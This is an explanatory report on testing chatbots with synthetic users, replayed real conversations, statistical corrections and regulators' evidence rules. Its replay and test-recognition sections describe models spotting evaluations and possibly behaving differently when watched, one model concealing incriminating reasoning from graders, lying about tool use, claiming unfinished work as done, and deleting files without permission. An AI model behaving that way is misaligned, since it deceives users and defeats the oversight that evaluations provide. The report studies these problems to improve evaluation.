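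The researchers made rejected responses about twice as likely to be sampled for labels as chosen ones, then analysed the sample as if it were random. They repeated this 100 times and estimated average satisfaction in 63 groups, one for each combination of model and type of conversation. Because PRISM has a rating for every response, they could compare each estimate with the true average. The estimates were biased, and drawing more labels did not remove the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

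Even mild selection made the estimated average rating much less accurate. When the sample included 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample was only 0.029, and the bias was typical of an online opt-in survey. A formula published by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng in 2018 converts that correlation into a bias of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The average of the roughly 3,400 labels was therefore about as accurate as the average of 63 random ones.

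Prediction-powered inference did not fix this. The judge, GPT-5 nano, scored chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while participants rated them about 28 points higher. Compared with the participants, the judge was therefore more generous to rejected responses than to chosen ones. The labelled sample had too many rejected responses, so the correction made the estimate too low. A judge that reproduced the full 28-point difference would have removed the bias, but an analyst with only the biased labels can't tell whether a judge does this.

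An analyst who knows how the labels are biased can correct for it. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) consider raters who differ from the target users, such as young crowdworkers rating a health chatbot used mostly by older women. The researchers have a model rate each response in a given persona, and use these ratings to help predict human ratings. They then correct the predictions with the crowdworkers' actual ratings, giving a rating more weight if that kind of rater and content is more common among the real users. Like the doubly robust method for surveys, this works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. In simulations, it tolerated more sampling bias than prediction-powered inference did.

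Real raters of each kind are still needed alongside the persona ratings. If no woman over 70 could have rated anything, no weighting of the other raters can make up for their absence. A persona of a 75-year-old may help the predictions, but without ratings from real 75-year-olds, the analyst has to rely on the model's uncorrected predictions for that group. Guerdan and colleagues also assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations.

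### Synthetic consumer panels

In a synthetic consumer panel, a language model plays a set of customers and answers questions such as whether they would buy a product at a given price. Tigre and Souto distinguish panels made up of the wrong people from panels whose people give the wrong answers, and propose three diagnostics.

| Diagnostic | Measure | Acceptable | Grounds for abandoning the panel |
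|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Effective size of the panel after reweighting to match real customers, as a share of its actual size | Above 10% | Below 1% |
| Calibration | Slope relating real answers to synthetic ones within each group, ideally 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Outside that range, or reversed in sign |
| Stability | Lowest rank correlation between different models' estimates for the groups | Above 0.80 | Below 0.50 |

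The overlap measure accounts for the information lost when a few panel members get very large weights. If a panel of 10,000 has an effective size of 100, the reweighted result is about as precise as one from 100 people. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

Agreement between models is the weakest of the three diagnostics. In one test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B all ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans in the same order by how warmly they felt towards the Democratic Party. But the models put Democrats' average warmth at 90, 84 and 55 out of 100, while the average among real Democrats was 73. Tigre and Souto therefore hold that overlap and stability can rule out a panel before anyone collects human answers, but that approving one requires human answers to the question at hand.

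Correcting a panel also requires a complete *invitation frame*, a list of everyone the company invited to answer, with their attributes, the model's prediction for each person and a record of who replied. Suppose the shop asks 10,000 customers whether the chatbot solved their problem, and 800 reply. The analyst predicts an answer for all 10,000, using the model's prediction as one input, then adds the errors observed among the 800, weighting each error by the inverse of that customer's estimated chance of replying. This has the same structure as prediction-powered inference, but the analyst has to estimate each customer's chance of being in the labelled data, which random sampling would have fixed in advance. If the shop had instead bought answers from a ready-made panel of 800 people, with no record of who had declined, the analyst could not estimate those chances, and Tigre and Souto offer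 no correction for this case.

Besides positivity, the method assumes that answers are *missing at random*, meaning that among customers with the same recorded attributes, those who don't reply would have answered like those who do.

Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which they knew the truth. The analyst had two models, one of who replies and one of what they answer, and the researchers could make these models right or wrong. The table gives the range of results across four kinds of survey, with a fifth in the last row.

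| Situation | Size of bias | Interval coverage (target 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | below 0.001 | 95–96% |
| Only the model of who replies is right | 0.003 to 0.030 | 99–100% |
| Only the model of the answers is right | below 0.001 | 88–94% |
| Both models wrong | 0.06 to 0.27 | 0–81% |
| Replying depends on the answer itself | 0.23 | 0–0.2% |

When only the model of the answers was correct, the estimates were accurate but the confidence intervals were too narrow. Intervals reported as 95% contained the true value as little as 88% of the time. When people's answers affected whether they replied, having both models correct did not help.

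Experiments with real answers gave the same contrast. Tigre and Souto took complete survey data on how warmly Americans felt towards the two main parties, hid some of the answers and tried to recover the average. When the hiding depended only on recorded attributes, the bias was at most 0.03 points on a 100-point scale. When it depended on the answers, the bias was 5.3 to 5.7 points, and at most 0.4% of the intervals contained the true average. A check designed to withhold any result based on a very small estimated chance of replying withheld one of the 2,000 results from runs where hiding depended on the answers.

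This is probably the normal case for a chatbot. Customers whom the chatbot has just failed may be too annoyed to fill in a survey, or they may be the only ones who do. Customers whom the shop never invited are outside the sampling frame, so the method cannot correct the results for them.

Tigre and Souto also withdrew a correction from an earlier version of their work. They found that its adjustment for the model's errors cancelled out algebraically, leaving an estimate that was mostly the average of the real answers. The correction had appeared to remove up to 99% of the bias because the real answers were accurate on their own. Anyone who reports a corrected synthetic estimate should therefore also report the estimate from the human data alone.

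### Synthetic answers to a new question

All these corrections need human answers to the question under study. Two newer methods instead estimate how wrong the model tends to be from earlier questions that have both human and synthetic answers.

Without such an allowance, generating more answers makes a confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. Hou and Wang work out a case in which 45% of people would say yes to a question and a model says yes 50% of the time. With 100 generated answers, a standard 95% interval contains the true 45% in 81.4% of repetitions. With 1,000 answers, it does so in 10.9%, because the interval is narrower and still centred near the model's 50%.

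Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, limit the number of generated answers so that the interval stays wide enough to allow for the model's error. To choose the number, an analyst takes earlier questions with known human results. For each possible number k, the analyst builds a slightly wider interval than the standard one from the first k generated answers to each question, and counts how often the human average falls outside it. The analyst then picks the largest k for which this happens on at most 2.5% of questions, provided that every smaller k also passes.

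The cut-off is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human averages also come from samples. When an interval misses the true value, the human sample's average lies beyond that value about half the time, which puts it outside the interval too. The number of observed misses is therefore at least about half the number of real ones.

The chosen k can be read as the number of people whose answers would be about as informative as the model's. If k is 60, an analyst who asks the model 10,000 times learns roughly as much about the public as one who asks 60 people once.

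The method's intervals have a coverage target of 95%, but their guaranteed coverage is only about 95% minus √(2/m), where m is the number of earlier questions. That is 81% for 100 questions and 90% for 800. Actual coverage may well be higher. The guarantee also assumes that the new question and the earlier ones are independent random draws from the same pool.

In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) estimate the model's error directly. For each earlier task, they calculate the gap between the human and synthetic results, with an interval for sampling error. They then add a low value from the range of past gaps to the lower end of the new task's synthetic interval, and a high value to the upper end. If the model has usually been 5 to 10 points too low, the lower end moves up by about 5 points and the upper end by about 10. Generating more synthetic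 answers now helps, because the allowance for the model's error no longer depends on their number.

They tested this on the same kind of question about warmth towards political and social groups. They had GPT-3.5 answer as real survey respondents, used 33 averages from 2016 to measure the gaps, and predicted the corresponding averages for 2020. The corrected intervals contained the real average in 97% of cases, against a target of 85%, while intervals that treated the generated answers as human contained it in 3%. The corrected intervals were typically 30 points wide on a 100-point scale, which would be too wide for most decisions.

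The method gave much narrower intervals when only the grades were synthetic. Tan and Zrnic used it to estimate how often people prefer each of 73 language models' answers to another model's, starting from an automatic rater's verdicts on real prompts. The intervals were typically 6.7 points wide and contained the win rate from human judgments for all 73 models. Intervals that treated the automatic rater's verdicts as correct contained it for 19% of the models.

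These results depend on *task exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the tasks carries no information. Before seeing any human data, an analyst should have no reason to expect the new task's gap to be larger than the others. Repeated waves of one survey come close to meeting this condition. Tan and Zrnic warn that in general it may be hard to find a suitable set of past tasks.

### Treating each stratum as a task

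Either method could in principle cover a stratum with no real data, if the maker treats each stratum as a task. Suppose the maker has both real and generated conversations in 39 languages, but only generated ones in Portuguese. The chatbot fails in 1% of the generated Portuguese conversations. Across the other languages, the real failure rate ranges from 0.5 percentage points below the generated rate to 6 points above it. Ignoring sampling error, Tan and Zrnic's method would put the real Portuguese failure rate between 0.5% and 7%.

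This applies sampling theory to languages instead of customers. If the maker had chosen at random which of the 40 languages to leave untested, that choice would make Portuguese exchangeable with the rest. In practice, a language is rarely missing by chance, which also weakened the extrapolation from a dozen tested languages. If the true Portuguese failure rate is 20%, the interval is badly wrong. The same objection applies to the method of Huang and colleagues, which needs random draws from one pool.

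Tan and Zrnic have a version for tasks that are only roughly exchangeable. It gives more weight to the past tasks that most resemble the new one. Its guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the new task differs from the old ones. For a language with no real conversations, the maker would have to guess that amount.

Even with random selection, the guarantee would apply only to the average over languages. In Hou and Wang's example, which averages over questions, intervals that are right 99% of the time for nine tenths of the questions and 59% of the time for the rest are right 95% of the time overall. Similarly, a method could be wrong about Bemba every time and still meet its guarantee across 40 languages. A shop with customers in Zambia needs a guarantee for Bemba, which neither method provides.

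The maker would also need a lot of real data to certify a low limit this way. With 39 languages and a 5% allowance for error in this step, the method uses the largest upper limit among the past gaps. To keep that limit below 0.1%, the maker would need at least 3,000 clean real conversations in each of the 39 languages, or 117,000 in total. If the shop can obtain real conversations in Portuguese, grading 3,000 of them would support the same limit without assuming anything about how Portuguese compares with other languages.

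## Testing on replayed real conversations

A developer whose chatbot is already in service can test the next version by having it answer messages that real users sent to the old one. This needs no generator, and the test includes users whom nobody would have thought to imitate. If the shop's chatbot fails in a fifth of its Portuguese conversations, and these make up 5% of all conversations, a random sample of about 300 real conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one of these failures.

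*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests models on replayed real conversations and how well those tests predicted what happened after release.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the previous model.
2. Cut each one after a user's message and discard everything that followed.
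3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, then grade them for each known kind. The share of answers with a given misbehaviour is the forecast for that misbehaviour.
5. After release, grade the new model's real answers in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a customer asked the shop's old chatbot about a late parcel, got a vague reply and wrote "so do I get my money back or not". The new chatbot receives this whole exchange and answers the last message. The test ends there because the logs can't show how the customer would have responded to the new answer. Williams and colleagues simulated further turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Stopping after one answer also means the test doesn't need a simulated user.

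### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues studied the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about the results of a web search. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the simulated and the real answers.

The forecasts for the two earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before they looked at the outcomes.

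They compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 (a report on the model's safety tests), error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the prompts about hate, but hateful content appeared in only 0.039% of its answers in real use. Still, if a new model does worse than the old one on the prompts, a developer might expect it to do worse in real use too.

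The simulation was much better than the Challenging Prompts at predicting the direction of change. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the prompts 7 times (54%). Only four of these cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the prompts predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

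Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. So the simulation could distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, but correlation is a limited measure of accuracy because forecasts that were all three times too low would have a correlation of 1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a more useful figure, a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

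Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were far worse. The table gives rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
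| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. In each of the last three rows, the simulation predicted an improvement, but the model got worse.

The simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score on the preregistered measure was slightly worse. The researchers point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates change most, and a developer can't tell which cases those are until after release. Even so, the simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, while the old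 rates alone would have given a developer no warning.

A maker who wants to certify a limit has to allow for such errors. To support the shop's limit of 0.1%, a forecast would have to be below 0.05% if forecasts could be too low by a factor of two, and below about 0.005% if they could be too low by a factor of 21.

### Changed users or imperfect replay?

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally works. Williams and colleagues separated these sources of error by running another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages people had sent to GPT-5.4 itself.

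Suppose the original forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 answers, the simulation with the new messages gives 20, and the real rate is 60. Changing the messages doubled the rate, so the change in users accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 3 comes from imperfect replay, because that simulation has the same model and users as real use. Together, the two errors make the forecast six times too low. They can also cancel. If the real rate had been 10, the forecast would have matched it despite two errors of a factor of 2 in opposite directions.

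For GPT-5.4, imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the replay was imperfect mainly because they ran the model through different software than ChatGPT uses, a mismatch they have since corrected.

This is good news for a developer replacing one version of a chatbot with the next, since software is easier to fix than a change in users. But the factor of 2.5 applies to the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in the same product, and it would probably be larger for a shop that had just opened in Brazil. For the median kind of misbehaviour, rates also varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing conversations from the most recent weeks.

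### Who is missing from the logs

A replay test also draws from a limited set of conversations. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. They also excluded conversations with attached files, because their software couldn't process attachments.

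These are all cases of undercoverage by rule, and several would matter to the shop. If its chatbot ran on an OpenAI model through the API, the frame would include none of its customers' conversations. The frame would also exclude a ChatGPT conversation in which someone attached a photo of a broken lamp and asked how to get a refund. People who opt out or choose a temporary chat may also ask about more sensitive things than other users do, but the remaining data can't show whether they do.

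The comparison after release can't reveal these gaps, because the researchers took the real rates from the same filtered traffic. Similarly, two landline polls can agree closely even though both miss people without landlines.

The logs also leave out future customers, people who gave up on the old chatbot, and uses that the old chatbot didn't allow. If the shop lets its new chatbot issue refunds directly, the logs won't include any customers who wrote in knowing that the chatbot could do that. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

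The logs include small groups, but often with too few conversations to certify how the model treats them. A group that makes up 1 in 1,000 users contributes only about 200 of 200,000 conversations, so even a run with no failures would leave the upper limit on the group's failure rate at 1.5%.

### Failures too rare to replay

Replayed conversations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A service with a billion conversations a year would see about a hundred such failures, but a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a higher rate would take 30 million conversations without a failure.

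The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive still. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their automated search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. They could be confident of ten appearances only if the misbehaviour occurred about 20 times on average in a sample that size, or roughly 3 times in 100,000 conversations. The search found nothing new. When they applied it retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which that model had introduced. This was the only known case they could test it on, and it was fairly common.

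Developers can oversample conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for the oversampling. They can also extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small sample, as Jones and colleagues did. That method needs test prompts that resemble those in deployment, and replayed logs resemble them more closely than generated prompts do. But the method's forecasts of the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time, and neither approach can find a failure that only a new feature makes possible.

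### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't replay a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that PersonaFactory also used. In 2023 and 2024, WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

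An average error factor below three is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old, but individual errors vary widely. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They report errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour involving agents and tools, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The average error factor for misaligned behaviour as a whole was only 3.6 in the same post, so a few extreme misses probably account for much of that difference.

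The way WildChat's conversations were collected helps explain what the dataset misses. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Few were long tasks of the kind people now give to agents. People also had good reason not to ask embarrassing medical questions on a service that published the conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to check a fully synthetic test. They ranked models from four companies by how often a judge model found any problem in their answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in generated conversations. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This is further evidence that synthetic tests can rank models correctly. It is weaker evidence that Petri measures the serious misbehaviour it was designed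 to provoke, because both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary failures such as made-up facts, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest.

### When a model recognises the test

Generated tests have another weakness, which replay seems largely to avoid. Models can often tell that they are being tested.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and classify each as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The evaluations were usually recognizable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

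Those evaluations were mostly exams, coding problems and staged temptations to misbehave, so a generated complaint about a parcel might be harder to recognise as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a more varied set of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies that keep their models' weights private, the newest model scored highest.

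Replay may also be easier to recognise than the 5.1% suggests. In that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model tested before release continues conversations that contain an older model's answers. Li and colleagues found that which model had written a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with new ones did not remove this effect. The effect may be small between two versions of GPT-5, but an auditor who replays ChatGPT conversations with another company's model should expect a larger one.

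Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from WildChat prompts using only the models' internal activity. Yet across the six models, more than 93.9% of the outputs showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested.

Recognition differs from undercoverage because it affects conversations that are in the test. Suppose the maker's generated set contains a close match for every conversation the shop will ever have, so that the covered share is 100%. If the chatbot follows the refund policy only when it recognises a test, the maker will still certify a failure rate that is too low. Neither reweighting nor adding more kinds of customer can correct this. In the bound for untested users, the error belongs in g, the difference between matched real and synthetic conversations.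 Undercoverage can also occur in a test that no model could recognise, for example if the test contains no Portuguese speakers.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. A chatbot that miscounts the days since a purchase will presumably do the same in a test. Deception is a greater worry, because a model that deceives users might stop whenever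 it detects a test.

### Replaying work that uses tools

An agent can delete files or issue refunds, so a replay with real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task. With a basic imitation, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

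OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks, also from inside the company, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, as they did for misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT study, some of the drop in flags may come from misbehaviour they could no longer see.

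Anthropic used replay for a narrower purpose, testing whether models take destructive actions, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It collected internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session just before the destructive step and had both Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used.

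Sessions chosen this way can show whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but not how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use. Anthropic points out that a new model with equally serious failures in different situations would look safer than it was. Outside testers also found that reproducing real tasks didn't fully disguise a test. Mythos Preview distinguished real sessions from reproductions with 78% accuracy in one set-up and 74% in another.

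### Staged release

Replay can't show how users react to the new model or whether its tools work in practice. Developers can learn this by releasing the model to a few people first. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank, treats simulation as a filter before that stage. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed faults such as failed tool calls. But tools that could change a customer's records returned made-up responses in the simulation, so the paper leaves deployment decisions to tests with live customers.

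Results from an early stage of deployment may not hold for later users if the two groups differ. OpenAI began with a restricted internal deployment of Astra, then made it more widely available to its staff as a coding agent. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Both are sensible ways to contain a dangerous fault, but employees and selected partners are not a random sample of the public, so a low failure rate among them is weak evidence of how often the model would fail with other users.

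The shop could instead route a random 1% of its conversations to the new chatbot. Every current customer would have some chance of taking part, including those who write in Portuguese, send photos or type only two words. If 3,000 of these conversations produced no failures, that would support the 0.1% limit for the shop's current customers. But any failures would affect real customers. If the true failure rate were 1%, about 30 of the 3,000 conversations would go wrong. The shop could correct some failures, such as a mistaken promise of a refund, but not the disclosure of a customer's address.

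## What regulators accept as evidence

The shop can decide how much evidence it wants before a new chatbot talks to customers, while a company that sells driverless shuttles or software for reading medical scans has to convince an authority first. Lawmakers and regulators have therefore had to consider whom a test must represent and how far simulation can replace real cases.

### Test data under the EU AI Act

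The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A shop's customer-support chatbot isn't normally high-risk, but it probably would be if it decided which customers could pay in instalments.

The amended law, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, sets the standard for the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups the system is intended for, and reflect the place and setting where it will be used. If the shop offered instalments to customers in Portugal, a test with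 only English conversations would be hard to defend under either of those last two requirements.

Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" and doesn't mention synthetic data, so a provider may presumably use generated conversations if they meet the same standard as collected ones. Providers must also track where their data came from, state what they assume the data represent, and look for gaps that would stop them from complying. A provider that tests on simulated customers would therefore have to state that it assumes they behave like real ones. But the article doesn't prescribe a way to check that assumption, such as repeating some of the conversations with people.

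Providers can meet the standard by using several data sets together. For example, a provider could combine generated conversations about common requests with real ones from customers the generator imitates badly. This wouldn't show how the model treats a group that appears in none of the sets.

Finding such a gap requires knowing who the customers are, but privacy law restricts the collection of sensitive details such as ethnicity and health. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, eases this restriction slightly. Providers of high-risk systems could already process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI, where strictly necessary.

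The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, so Article 10 doesn't yet bind anyone. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These standards are supposed to turn general duties into requirements a company can follow and an assessor can check. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is preparing them. Davenport (2025), a convenor in that committee, was already presenting the article's demands in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. A year later, lawmakers still described the standards as delayed.

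The Act also covers the reporting of serious incidents and the monitoring of systems after they reach the market. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on this monitoring among the documents the Commission must publish.

### Medical devices and intended use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a medical device for a stated *intended use*. The manufacturer also has to say which condition and which patients the device is for. If the FDA clears a program to find pneumonia in adults' chest scans, the clearance doesn't extend to infants. No one can judge whether the test data represent the target population until the manufacturer has named it.

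*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, is the FDA's main guidance for this kind of software. It covers what to submit before marketing and how to manage a device over its lifetime. An appendix shows manufacturers how to include a *model card*, a short description of an AI model, in the summary of an application. The FDA has since put finishing the document on its agenda. Even the final version will contain only nonbinding recommendations, so it can't give manufacturers a right to rely on generated scans or forbid them from using any. The agency will still have to judge each application.

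Generated scans are most tempting where real ones are scarce. Each is labeled with what the developer specified it should show, but the label may not fit the scan. In the chest-scan study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a separate classifier usually put the generated scans in a different age group from the one requested. The researchers recommended their method only for ranking groups of patients. A manufacturer could use a ranking to decide which group needs more real data, but an application would normally have to state how often the device detects the disease, which a ranking doesn't show.

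Updates raise the question again, because a retrained model may treat some patients differently. The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers updates that a manufacturer can foresee. In its application, the manufacturer describes the planned changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This speeds up improvements but makes the choice of test data more important, because the agency won't review each new version before patients encounter it.

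### Why vehicle makers need simulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on a fixed route. The 2022 text is a useful example because it explains in detail how to check a simulation, though the Commission has since amended the regulation, partly to add an annex on automated parking (European Commission, 2026).

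The manufacturer first declares an *operational design domain*, the conditions for which it designed the system, such as daylight, no snow and the streets of one district. Unlike an operational profile, this list doesn't have to include how often each condition occurs.

Within those conditions, the vehicle must not be riskier than a human-driven one in a comparable service. The manufacturer has to show this both overall and for each scenario that matters for safety. Requiring separate evidence for each scenario would also be useful for chatbots. In the earlier example, the overall failure rate was 3.2%, but the rate in stratum C was 20%. Under a similar requirement for each stratum, the maker would have had to examine C separately.

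The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show at 95% confidence that it meets that limit. A fleet of 100 shuttles running day and night would take about 34 years to log those hours, so manufacturers can't show this by test driving alone before they start selling.

Manufacturers can instead simulate the situations most likely to cause a crash. The regulation lists a minimum set of these and requires them to derive others from data and expert knowledge. For critical situations, the simulated values, such as the speed of a car cutting in, shouldn't be limited to those in existing databases. A generator of synthetic evaluation sets can likewise produce cases that don't appear in logs of real use.

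### How authorities check a simulator

Manufacturers must show that their simulator is credible for how they use it. Most of the steps in showing this have a counterpart for simulated customers.

| What the vehicle maker must do | What the chatbot's maker could do |
|---|---|
| State the simulator's purpose, assumptions and limits | List the languages and requests that the generator can imitate |
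| Record which version produced each result | Keep the model, instructions and filters behind each conversation |
| Find the inputs that affect the results most | Vary message length, politeness and the model playing the customer |
| Compare simulated results with real ones on chosen measures | Give people and simulated customers the same tasks and compare failure rates |
| Justify how large a difference is acceptable | Set the largest acceptable difference before seeing the results |
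| Estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin | Add the possible difference to the certified limit |

The last step corresponds to *g* in the worst-case bound, the most by which the failure rate in real conversations could exceed the rate in matching synthetic ones. This margin could be large for a chatbot. On τ-bench, the most favourable simulated users raised one agent's success rate by about 14 percentage points. A maker who added a margin that large could not certify a failure rate limit of 0.1%.

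The whole assessment produces an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence. If the chatbot's maker had compared simulated and real customers only on refund requests in English, its envelope would cover only those requests.

The regulation allows some extrapolation. Manufacturers must choose enough validation scenarios for the simulator to behave "in the same manner" in scenarios outside that set. Extrapolation is often reasonable for braking, because the same physics applies on an untested bend. It is less reasonable for other people's reactions, which a traffic simulator also has to imitate. If simulated drivers always give way, the results will be misleading, just as they would be if the simulated customers in an AI evaluation were always polite. The regulation asks manufacturers to support their assumptions with evidence such as accident data and studies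 of real driving.

The approval authority reviews the manufacturer's documents about the simulator and may run physical tests of it, but doesn't have to. It also isn't allowed to substitute its own judgment for the manufacturer's on whether the simulation team is competent. Independent evidence therefore has to come mainly from tests of the vehicle itself.

### Physical tests

Under the 2022 text, approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must carry out or watch a minimum set of physical tests, on a track or on the road, wherever they are relevant to the vehicle's declared conditions. In one test, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h, and in another, the vehicle turns right across the path of a cyclist going 15 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare the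 vehicle for one known test.

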